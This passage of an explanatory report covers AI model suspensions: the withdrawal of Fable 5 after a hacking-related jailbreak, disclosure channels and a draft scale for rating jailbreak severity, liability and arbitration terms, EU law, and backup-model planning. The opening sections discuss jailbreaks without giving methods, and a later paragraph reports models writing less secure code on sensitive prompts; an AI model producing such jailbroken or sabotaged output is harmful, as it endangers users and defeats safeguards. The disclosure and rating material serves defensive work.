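The company also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that they can run their own tests before release, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These steps should make a sudden withdrawal less likely but may not prevent one, because the government had already helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. The company did not promise customers notice or credits if another model is withdrawn.

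Anthropic opened a channel through which outside researchers can report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel because researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement and may tell other affected companies, but notes that it pays nothing and excludes jailbreaks on other subjects, such as biological weapons. Most AI companies leave jailbreaks out of their reporting programmes. A better channel might not have changed much in June, since Amazon had told Anthropic about its finding promptly, but the two companies and the government had no agreed way to rate its severity.

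### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The table applies the four criteria to Amazon's technique. The ratings are an outsider's reading of the public accounts and did not come from Anthropic or the government.

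| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than existing tools allow | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many targets or types of attack | Probably above zero, because it revealed several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Uncertain: the prompt was simple, but Moussouris describes further manual work |
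| Discoverability | Anybody can easily obtain the technique | Low while Amazon kept it confidential, high once the press had reported the prompt |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating, whatever its other scores would have been. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that led to Fable 5's worldwide withdrawal should therefore be rated CJS-0.

That rule makes sense. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a model that could find it would have been enormously valuable to an attacker. The same ability adds nothing today because every security scanner already looks for the flaw.

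An official who accepted the NSA's view would fill in the table differently. If the technique opened the way to abilities that no other model has, its capability gain could be as high as the maximum of 4, and the other three scores would then count as well. The result depends mostly on the one judgement that the two sides disputed in June. Even so, the scale would have let them argue about whether GPT-5.5 or Kimi can produce the same output, which engineers can test, probably within a day. That is a better question than whether the model is a national security threat, which is hard to answer in 90 minutes.

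A provider that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, and Anthropic does not say in the draft who would settle a disagreement. As a protection, reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. One reason for raising it is that a jailbreak uses some basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. Moussouris made a similar argument in Anthropic's defence, writing that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and a reviewer could cite it as a reason for a higher rating. Anthropic does not make clear whether reviewers can still raise the level once a zero has ended the calculation.

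The scale also doesn't include a level at which a government should order a withdrawal. Anthropic commits to starting work on countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks. Customers can learn something from this about how Anthropic would respond, but not whether Commerce would leave the model running in the meantime.

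*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. The system resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. Its criteria include capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four, although it is not confirmed that the Forum built on Anthropic's draft. The Forum's system was then still a proposal, and no government is known to have agreed to consult either scale before ordering a company to withdraw a model.

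## Legal remedies for a wrongful suspension

A business that loses a day's work to a mistaken suspension will probably recover little or nothing from the provider. Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for suspensions. OpenAI's terms leave more room for a claim, but bringing one could easily cost more than a small firm lost. A court can order a provider to restore access, but seldom fast enough to help. European customers have some further rights, mostly concerning data and the provider's reasons for the suspension, but several of the laws that grant these rights may not cover a model API.

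### What the contracts exclude

In clause I.3 of its Commercial Terms, Anthropic accepts "no liability" for any loss a customer suffers because of a "Service Suspension", including lost data and profits. For other breaches, clause L.3 excludes indirect losses (the knock-on effects of a breach), such as lost profits, revenue, contracts and production, and the cost of buying a substitute service. It caps liability for any remaining losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent or could have foreseen the loss.

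OpenAI's agreement does not specifically exclude liability for suspensions. The May 2025 version limits OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and excludes indirect losses, including lost profits. Neither limit applies to wilful misconduct or gross negligence, which is far more serious than ordinary carelessness. OpenAI also promises that its services will work, in all material respects, as its documentation describes. A customer locked out by mistake could argue that OpenAI broke that promise. Anthropic provides its service "as is" and makes no equivalent promise.

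OpenAI replaced that version on 1 January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, which archives terms of service, quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from the new text and gives the same 12-month cap in its summary. The exceptions to the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct also remain, according to the company's *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026).

A suspended customer may also lose prepaid money, because OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow the company to suspend or terminate a customer's credit balance along with its access. The May 2025 agreement gives customers 30 days from the date of an invoice to dispute it, and they must pay the undisputed part in the meantime. A customer that wants to contest a charge should do so immediately rather than wait for the outcome of its appeal, which may take longer than 30 days.

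### Illustration: one lost working day

Suppose a firm pays a provider $20,000 a month, and a wrongful suspension stops its 60 employees from working for an eight-hour day. If an hour of each employee's time is worth $60, the firm loses

60 × 8 × $60 = $28,800.

The 12-month cap would be $240,000, so it doesn't affect this claim. The claim depends on whether the contract allowed the suspension and whether a day of idle staff counts as a direct or indirect loss.

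| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The contract allowed the suspension | Nothing | Nothing |
| It did not, and idle time is a direct loss | Up to $28,800, if the exclusion for suspensions does not apply | Up to $28,800 |
| It did not, and idle time is an indirect loss | At most the day's fees, about $670 | The day's fees, or up to $28,800 if OpenAI was grossly negligent |

Anthropic would argue that idle staff are lost "production", which is on its list of excluded losses. The firm could reply that the list only gives examples of indirect loss, and that idle staff are a direct result of a lockout. OpenAI's clause doesn't mention production, so the firm would have a somewhat better argument against OpenAI.

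The $28,800 is also a generous estimate, because few people stop work completely when they lose an AI tool. If the suspension halved their output, the loss would be $14,400, and the firm would need records to prove even that. Any customer that may want to claim would benefit from recording who was affected, for how long, and what they did instead.

Anthropic's terms also exclude the cost of substitute services, so a customer that limits the damage by paying for another model for the day cannot count on recovering that money, even though it was sensibly spent. OpenAI's clause does not name this cost, but OpenAI could still argue that it is indirect.

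Legal fees would soon use up whatever the firm might win. At an assumed rate of $600 an hour, $28,800 pays for 48 hours of work. In California, each side normally pays its own legal fees unless a contract or statute provides otherwise, and neither agreement generally lets the winner recover them. A claim makes more sense for a company that lost access for weeks, but much of its loss would be lost profits and business, which are the main targets of the liability exclusions in both contracts.

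### If Anthropic had no reasonable belief

Anthropic's exclusion covers a "Service Suspension", which the contract defines at the end of the list of grounds on which Anthropic may suspend, such as a reasonable belief that the customer broke the rules. A customer can therefore argue that a suspension without any of those grounds is not a "Service Suspension", so the exclusion does not protect Anthropic from a claim over it.

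This is a good argument on the wording, and it also makes commercial sense. If the exclusion covered every suspension, Anthropic could cut off a customer for no reason and owe nothing, and the list of grounds would have little purpose.

Anthropic's best answer may be that, in the phrase "reasonably believes or determines", "reasonably" applies only to "believes", so any determination is enough, however poor. That reading would make "reasonably" almost useless, since Anthropic could call each of its decisions a determination. When a contract is unclear, California law can favour the party that did not write it, but under Anthropic's terms neither side counts as the drafter. The customer would therefore have to win on the wording and purpose of the clause.

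It is harder to prove that the belief was unreasonable, because a mistake alone is not enough and Anthropic holds most of the evidence, such as the filter's scores and any reviewer's notes. The customer would have a strong case if Anthropic had confused it with another organisation, or if nobody had looked at flags that a reviewer could have quickly dismissed.

A provider's belief can also stop being reasonable after the suspension begins. Suppose a veterinary supplier proves on Tuesday that its questions about anthrax came from vets, but Anthropic doesn't answer and keeps it locked out until Friday of the following week. The supplier could accept that Anthropic was entitled to suspend it and claim only for the days after Tuesday. Anthropic would argue that the suspension was valid when it began and that the exclusion covers all of its consequences. The contract doesn't settle this, but a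 documented appeal supports the customer's claim much better than its own belief in its innocence.

A customer that wins this argument is still subject to the ordinary limits in clause L.3. An arbitrator might also limit its damages to losses over 30 days, since Anthropic could lawfully have ended the contract on 30 days' notice.

### Good faith under California law

California law governs both providers' standard contracts for customers outside Europe. It implies a duty of good faith and fair dealing in every contract, which matters most when one side has discretion that affects the other. A provider that suspended a customer out of spite, or invented a violation to escape a low-priced contract, would probably breach this duty. A provider that relied in good faith on a filter's mistaken flag probably would not, although it might if it refused to look at clear evidence of the mistake.

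The duty cannot override what a contract expressly permits, so it doesn't require Anthropic to give advance warning when the terms promise none. Breaching it usually leads to ordinary contract damages, which the same exclusions and caps would limit.

California law invalidates some exclusions of liability, even if both parties agreed to them. Under Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code, a company cannot exclude liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot cap its damages for wilful injury either. But the court still allows companies to limit their liability for a breach of contract that violates no separate legal duty, and most wrongful suspensions would be breaches of this kind.

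Suing for negligence instead is unlikely to help. California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses caused by a breach of contract. Otherwise, customers could avoid almost any limit they had agreed to by describing the breach as negligence.

### Irish law for European customers

Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also applies Irish law to customers in these places, so English law does not govern a London firm's contract with either company.

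A business has a weaker good-faith argument under Irish law. In *Flynn v Breccia* (2017), the Irish Court of Appeal declined to recognise a general duty of good faith in commercial contracts. A tribunal would probably still expect a provider to use its discretion honestly and rationally, as English courts do, but that standard is easy to meet for a provider with a reviewer's note on file.

A 1980 Irish statute implies a term into service contracts that the supplier will use due skill, care and diligence. Businesses can expressly exclude that term in contracts with each other. Anthropic's terms disclaim implied warranties, including those that arise from statute, so a business customer probably cannot rely on the implied term. The argument about the definition of a "Service Suspension" works much the same way under Irish law as under California law, and is probably the better one to pursue.

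### From a dispute notice to arbitration

A customer cannot normally start with a lawsuit. Both providers require informal talks, then arbitration, in which a private arbitrator makes a binding decision.

Under Anthropic's terms, the customer sends a dispute notice and the two sides have 45 days to settle. If they don't, either may take the dispute to a single arbitrator. Customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK arbitrate in Dublin, and everyone else in San Francisco. Both sides give up jury trials and class actions.

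OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows 60 days for informal talks, which the customer starts by completing a form. During that time, either side can insist on a settlement conference, and the deadline for bringing a claim is paused. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* still gives 60 days but refers to the terms for consumers and teachers, so a business should check the period in its own agreement. ConductAtlas quotes the current business terms as still requiring arbitration through National Arbitration and Mediation, a private company.

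The party that starts an OpenAI arbitration pays the filing fees. If the arbitrator finds its claim frivolous, it must also pay the other side's costs. The hearing can take place by phone or video, or on the documents alone, which helps customers far from California.

If a faulty filter suspended hundreds of businesses at once, they could not bring a class action against OpenAI or Anthropic. Under OpenAI's agreement, however, when at least 25 claimants with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees per batch. That could make a $28,800 claim affordable to pursue. Anthropic's terms contain no such arrangement.

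OpenAI also allows individual claims in small claims court, where a customer needs no lawyer. Since 2024, California has capped most companies' claims there at $6,250, so the firm in the example could not claim its whole loss. A smaller customer could recover a month's subscription or a modest credit balance that OpenAI had wrongly kept.

Anthropic accepts most contractual notices by email, but not a demand for arbitration or a notice that the customer is seeking equitable relief, such as an injunction. A customer should also have those delivered on paper, since sending them only by email could waste a week.

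### Why an injunction rarely comes in time

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Anthropic's terms let either side seek one before the 45 days have passed. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement exempts injunctions from arbitration only when they would stop misuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property. This favors OpenAI, because a suspended customer will almost never want such an order. California law also lets a court grant temporary relief to a party in arbitration if the award might otherwise be worthless, so OpenAI's customers may still be able to go to court.

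In a US federal court, a customer that wants access restored before the case is over must show four things:

- It is likely to win the case.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides favours it.
- The order would serve the public interest.

Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot put right. The firm in the example calculated its loss at $28,800, which suggests that damages would compensate it. A start-up whose only product runs on the suspended model can argue that it will go out of business, and courts take that more seriously. It will still have to explain why it cannot switch to another model, and a good emergency plan would weaken its case.

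The customer must also persuade a judge that it will probably win, usually before it has seen the provider's evidence. If the provider submits a short statement that its filters detected hacking attempts, few judges will order the provider to restore access the same day.

The closest precedent is *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*. Amazon's cloud division suspended Parler, a social network, in January 2021 because of violent posts. Parler sued the next day and asked the court to order Amazon to restore its service. The judge refused ten days later. Parler had argued that Amazon owed it 30 days to correct any breach, but the contract also let Amazon suspend service immediately, and Parler had not denied that it was breaking the rules when Amazon suspended it. A wrongly flagged business would deny breaking the rules, so its case would be stronger. The ruling still shows that a 30-day period to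 correct breaches before termination gives a customer little protection if the contract separately allows immediate suspension.

Ten days is quick for a court, and far too slow for a suspended company. Belo had its accounts back in about 15 hours.

Customers outside Europe have a faster option under Anthropic's terms, because their arbitration rules provide for an emergency arbitrator. The arbitration company usually appoints one within 24 hours of a request, and the arbitrator sets a timetable within about two business days. The customer must still prove irreparable harm. The rules for Anthropic's European customers have no equivalent, so those customers would have to go to the Irish courts.

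European customers have one advantage when they challenge a suspension, which is that they can cite the contract's limits on damages as a reason for an injunction. In *AB v CD* (2014), a licensor tried to end a company's licence to market an online trading platform. Their contract excluded lost profits and capped damages, as Anthropic's does. The English Court of Appeal held that such limits can make damages an inadequate remedy, and it barred the licensor from ending the licence until an arbitrator had decided the dispute. Irish courts don't have to follow English decisions but often find them persuasive.

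Irish judges usually want a strong case before ordering a party to take an active step, such as switching an account back on. The customer could argue that it only wants things left as they were before the dispute.

Applying for an injunction makes most sense when a suspension has lasted more than a week, the provider has stopped answering, and the business can show from its accounts that it may not survive. Speed matters because a judge will wonder why a business at risk of failing waited a month to apply.

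### EU laws on suspensions, data and outages

Four EU laws might help a European customer in different circumstances, but none gives a business a general right to have its model access restored.

| Law | What it could give a suspended customer | Does it reach a business using a model API? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Reasons for the suspension | Probably not, unless the provider also stores content for the customer |
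| Platform-to-Business Regulation | Reasons, and a chance to dispute the facts | No, in ordinary use |
| Data Act | Its data, help in switching, and protection from some unfair terms | Probably, though this is unsettled |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Contract terms on outages and exit | Yes, if the customer is a regulated financial firm |

The Digital Services Act requires companies that store content for users, whether businesses or individuals, to give specific reasons when they suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of their rules. A basic model API doesn't fit the law's definition of hosting very well, because it receives a request, returns an answer and may store neither on the customer's behalf. A service that also keeps a customer's files fits better. The right to an internal complaint and an outside review is narrower, covering only services that spread users'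 content to the public.

Anthropic accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act and treats the rest of the service as outside it. Anthropic has an interest in reading the Act narrowly, but its reading is probably right for the API. A customer that buys a model through a cloud company may have a better argument that the Act applies, since the Act treats cloud storage as hosting. Customers lose little by citing the duty to give reasons in an appeal, as long as they don't rely on it.

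The **Platform-to-Business Regulation** comes closest to what a wrongly suspended business needs, but it only covers services that connect businesses with consumers. When a marketplace suspends a seller, it must give reasons, let the seller dispute the facts, and restore the seller without undue delay if it reverses the decision. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the relationship. Letslaw's *Digital Omnibus Regulation*, a law firm's note, describes the people these rules protect as the sellers, partners and suppliers who operate within a platform. A shop that uses a model to answer its customers' emails is not selling through the model's provider. The position might be different for a developer who sells through an AI company's app store.

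The European Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several EU digital laws. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) points out that the EU's Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from the regulation, so legislators would have to renegotiate that act first. EU governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The regulation still applied at that point.

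The **Data Act** is more promising. Since September 2025, it has given cloud customers the right to move to another provider and take their data with them. After a notice period of at most two months, the old provider must normally complete the switch within 30 days, and it must keep the service running in the meantime. A hosted model looks much like the on-demand computing services that the Act describes, but no settled ruling confirms that it is one. It is also unclear whether a customer could defeat a suspension by giving notice that it wants to leave. The right is most useful to a customer that can't get its stored conversations or files out of a closed account.

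The Act also protects businesses from unfair terms about data that another company imposes on them. Such terms are not binding if they exclude liability for gross negligence or deliberate acts in connection with data obligations. Anthropic's exclusion for suspensions covers "any loss of data" and makes no exception for gross negligence, so a European business that permanently lost its data could argue that this part of the clause is not binding. The clause would still block a claim for the cost of idle staff, because that claim is unrelated to data.

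To use this protection, the customer must have tried to negotiate the term and failed. An email sent before signing that asks Anthropic to change the liability clause could determine whether the protection applies in a later dispute, even if Anthropic never answers it. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* lists the Data Act among the laws that the same package would amend, so customers should check the current text before relying on any of this.

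Since January 2025, the **Digital Operational Resilience Act** has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. This requirement would normally cover a hosted model that a bank uses continuously. If the model supports a critical or important function, such as checking payments for fraud, the contract must include an exit plan and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

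Anthropic's standard Commercial Terms contain no such period. A bank that signed them for a critical function would have a problem with its own regulator, because the Act places most of these duties on the financial firm. The provider would not break the law merely by suspending the bank. But the Act gives a bank a strong reason to insist on better terms, because the bank can tell the provider that it is not allowed to buy without them.

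### What customers have sued over

Two lawsuits from June 2026 involve customers of Anthropic, but neither concerns a mistaken suspension.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government over the withdrawal of Fable 5. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, the kind of people the export order targeted. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company seeking an injunction needs to claim this kind of harm.

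Legion also claims in its complaint against the US government that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That claim may help show that the government's order injured Legion, but it would be a weak basis for suing Anthropic under its standard terms. Those terms let Anthropic suspend a service that the law forbids it to provide, and excuse it from delays beyond its reasonable control.

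The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Had they stayed in place, a judge considering an injunction might have asked how Legion's survival could depend on a model that had been available for only a few days. Legion's answer, according to TechSpot, was that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive.

In *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), Karl Kahn, who upgraded to Anthropic's Max plans, alleges that they deliver far less than the promised five or twenty times the usage of the Pro plan. He wants refunds for subscribers and permission to sue on behalf of others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*, Anthropic declined to comment and the allegations are unproven. A business on the Commercial Terms has agreed not to join a class action. If Kahn wins, the case could help customers who received less than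 they paid for, but a suspended business would still have to overcome the exclusion in its contract.

Arbitration is private, so a customer may already have won or lost a case over an AI provider's mistaken suspension without it becoming public. Lawyers have to argue from rulings about other services, and those rulings are inconsistent.

American users who sued social networks over bans have mostly lost. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court rejected a writer's claims over a permanent ban, largely because of Section 230, a federal law that protects online services when they decide what users may publish. An AI provider might try the same defence, but it fits less well because a company that sends private requests to a model isn't publishing anything.

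European courts have been more willing to require a fair procedure. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2021 that Facebook's rules on blocking accounts were invalid because they did not require the company to warn users beforehand, give a reason and consider their reply. A business would struggle to use that ruling against Anthropic or OpenAI, whose contracts are governed by Irish law.

A freelancer may have legal protection that a company lacks, because EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people but does not protect companies. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this law to drivers whom Uber had removed from its app, and found that human involvement in most of those decisions was little more than symbolic. A self-employed translator who loses a paid account could use the same law to ask whether a person made the decision and what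 that person looked at.

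## Keeping work running when a provider cuts access

A business that loses access to a model can keep working only if it has another one ready, and which model will work depends on why it lost the first. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, most customers could switch to an older Claude model. Belo could not have done that, because it had lost access to all Claude models.

The table matches five kinds of cut-off with four backups. One backup is an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it.

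| What has happened | Older model, same provider | Same model through a cloud company | Second provider | Open-weight model on the company's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks certain requests | Often works | Probably fails, because similar filters apply | May work, though its own filters may object | Works, unless the model itself refuses |
| The provider has an outage | Works if the fault affects only one model | Often works | Works | Works |
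| The provider suspends the organisation | Fails | May work | Works | Works |
| A government orders one model withdrawn | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| A government restricts all the leading hosted models | Works only if the order spares older models | Fails | Fails | Works |

Getting the same model through a cloud company helps a suspended organisation only if the cloud company runs the model itself. AWS does this in Amazon Bedrock but not in Claude Platform on AWS. Even when the cloud company runs the model, the organisation should ask Anthropic before moving locked-out staff onto it, because the move could count as getting around the ban.

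A second provider protects against more. If each provider independently locked out a given firm on one day in 500, both would do so on the same day about once in 250,000 days. But the lockouts may be related, because the firm sends both providers the same kind of work. If Anthropic's filters wrongly flag a toxicology laboratory's text as a poisoner's, the laboratory will send the same text to OpenAI, which also has filters and admitted in its notice about mistaken suspensions that it can lock out the wrong people.

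*Total Recall*, which the research firm Forrester published while Fable 5 was offline, argues that relying on any single leading model is now a continuity risk. Forrester thinks it would be a mistake to switch to a non-US provider, since another government could restrict that one, but recommends exploring foreign providers as backups. This advice seems right for most firms.

Many large companies already pay more than one provider. In a survey of corporate technology chiefs by the venture capital firm a16z, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, commonly used several models at once, although people who choose a marketplace probably switch more readily than most.

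A firm that pays two providers can still lack a backup. Fortune (2026) reports that companies try different models for different tasks. If a firm uses Claude to write code and GPT to answer customers, it may risk suspension by either provider and have no tested replacement for either model.

A firm can also depend on the same provider twice without knowing it, because its helpdesk or accounting software may run on Claude too. Forrester suggests asking each supplier which models its product uses and whether it has tested an alternative. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of financial firms' reliance on a few AI providers, whose changes they can't control and often learn about at short notice.

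### Open-weight models as a backup

Nobody can remotely switch off a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own machines. The best open-weight models are good enough for most office work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on a general test of ability when it came out in July 2026, though it trailed Fable 5 and produced text at less than half the speed.

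Running such a model can require expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, which means a rack of specialised servers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma models are small enough to run on far cheaper hardware. A 60-person firm could use one to sort emails and summarise documents during a lockout, but its programmers would notice that it was less capable than the model they had lost.

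The company also needs people who can keep the model working. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines 705 failures that users of open models reported, and traces most of them to configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. A model that has sat unused for months after installation may therefore not start when the company needs it.

Renting servers avoids some of this work. The host could also suspend the company, but the company can move the same model to another host without changing its prompts.

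### The security objection to Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees objected to American companies using them. In their report, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) compare these models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because anyone can adapt and rename it, and that companies that adopt one also adopt its developers' priorities and assumptions.

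The report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The part of the report that Bot Mutiny read does not accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor of breaking the law.

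None of the three immediately responded to the report, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), so the replies mostly come from earlier in the dispute. Airbnb had said that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran a few Chinese ones only through approved US-based hosts (Outlook India, *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*). In July, nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump for targeted safeguards instead of a ban, which they warned would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

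A joint letter that month, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues more generally that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and that open weights keep customers from being locked in to one provider. Its signatories, who include Microsoft and Meta, concede that nobody can recall a released model. Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on, and the letter doesn't mention Chinese models, so it only partly answers the chairs.

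The chairs' case against Chinese models is weaker for an emergency backup than for a product's main model. Unlike a Chinese company's hosted service, a model on a company's own isolated machines can't send data to China. If Beijing restricts foreign access to new models, as the chairs say it has reportedly considered, the company still keeps the copy it has. The report also cites attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model, but an American firm's choice of backup would not have prevented them.

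The risk of insecure code is harder to dismiss, because tired engineers skip reviews during an outage. A firm that uses a Chinese model should keep it away from security-sensitive code. A firm that does federal work would be wiser to choose an American model now, although the chairs' proposals are not law and Washington had imposed no blanket ban by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It would give up some quality, since the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

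### What a business depends on besides the model

Between them, Belo and the agricultural technology company lost conversation histories, saved instructions, connected tools, administrator logins and access to their billing information, and switching to another model does not replace any of these.

Connections to tools take the longest to rebuild by hand. A coding assistant may have permission to read the company's code, run its tests and open its task list, and someone must grant each permission again on the new service. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, reduces this work. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that logins still differ between providers and that memory stored with one provider is costly to move.

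Prompts tuned for one model don't always work well on another, and tests of such transfers have had mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that using prompts tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average in a test of logical inference. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved results on chess puzzles and 16 made them worse. The small average changes suggest that reusing a prompt will seldom make results much worse. But neither test measured whether the models gave answers in an exact format, which business software often needs.

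Companies that have moved whole products describe more work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that one application's prompts grew from a few lines to a page for newer models, and calls the effort significant even with a prepared set of tests. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. An audit should therefore look for embedded models first.

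Customers' willingness to pay higher prices also suggests that they are reluctant to switch. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the traffic even though open models performed about 90% as well at a sixth of the price. By July 2026, the four leading US developers' closed models had only 23% of the traffic. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many customers can switch over a period of months when the saving is large enough. A suspended company would have to switch within hours.

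### Preparations, in order

**The company should export its data every month** while its account is active, because an export after a suspension may be almost empty, as Amir6 found. The copy should include conversations, saved instructions, prompts and a list of connected tools. It will contain any confidential material staff have typed in, so it needs the same protection as the company's other records.

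At least one administrator of the API account should sign in with an address that has no seat on the chat plan. The company should store the keys for its main and backup services in its own password vault, along with recent invoices and the provider's contact details. It should also open the backup account now, because other providers may not be accepting new customers in an emergency. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, temporarily stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026 because it could not meet demand.

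**Businesses can separate risky work from routine work.** Anthropic counts violations across a whole API account, so putting risky work in a separate workspace is not enough to protect the rest. A veterinary supplier could put its questions about anthrax in a separate organisation account, tell the provider why, and keep its payroll assistant elsewhere. Sending the anthrax questions to its backup provider too would risk losing both services over the same text. Separating the work openly also makes an appeal easier.

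To prepare a backup model, engineers should first list every program that names a particular model in its code, as Forrester advises, and move that name into a setting they can change in one place. They can then run their prompts on the backup with about 100 real tasks and compare the answers with ones they already trust. The tasks should include some that have triggered filters before. If the backup fails 5 of the 100, its true failure rate is probably between 2% and 11%, which may be fine for drafting emails but not for approving refunds.

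This testing is useful even if the provider never suspends access. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen AI products that has to replace its models about every 12 months because the old ones are retired.

A company can rehearse the switch by turning off its main model for half a day twice a year and seeing who gets stuck. Business Today quotes Belo's Pato Molina as saying that the drawback of keeping several platforms is the time and money it takes to train staff on each one. A rehearsal provides some of that training, and it can also show that a little-used backup account has a usage limit far too low for the whole firm.

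### Illustration: when a standby pays for itself

Suppose the 60-person firm that would lose $28,800 in a one-day lockout buys every employee a seat with a second provider. At an assumed $25 a month each, the standby costs $18,000 a year. If it saves 70% of the loss, each lockout it covers is worth 0.7 × $28,800 = $20,160, so it pays for itself at

$18,000 / $20,160 ≈ 0.9 lockouts a year.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

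| Situation | Loss per lockout | Cost of standby per year | Share of loss saved | Standby pays if a lockout comes at least once every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day, all work stops | $28,800 | $18,000 | 70% | 13 months |
| One day, output halves | $14,400 | $18,000 | 70% | 7 months |
| Five working days, all work stops | $144,000 | $18,000 | 70% | 5.6 years |
| One day, only ten standby seats | $28,800 | $3,000 | 30% | 2.9 years |

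No provider publishes how often it suspends businesses, but few firms can expect to be suspended every year. If suspensions are the only reason to buy backup seats, buying one for everyone is a poor purchase for this firm. Ten seats for the people whose work matters most are easier to justify, and a pay-per-use API account costs almost nothing when idle.

Ordinary outages strengthen the case for a standby because they also affect customers no filter has flagged. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents using a large provider's internal records. Engineers resolved many of them by rerouting traffic, so some customers may have noticed little. A standby set up in case of suspension covers the other incidents at no extra cost.

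A full standby makes most sense for a business that would lose much more than this in a day, or whose work cannot stop. A start-up whose only product runs on one model could lose its customers in a week. The average saving per year is the wrong test for that start-up because it might not survive the loss. A firm that mostly uses AI to draft emails can export its data every month and write its own emails until the provider answers.
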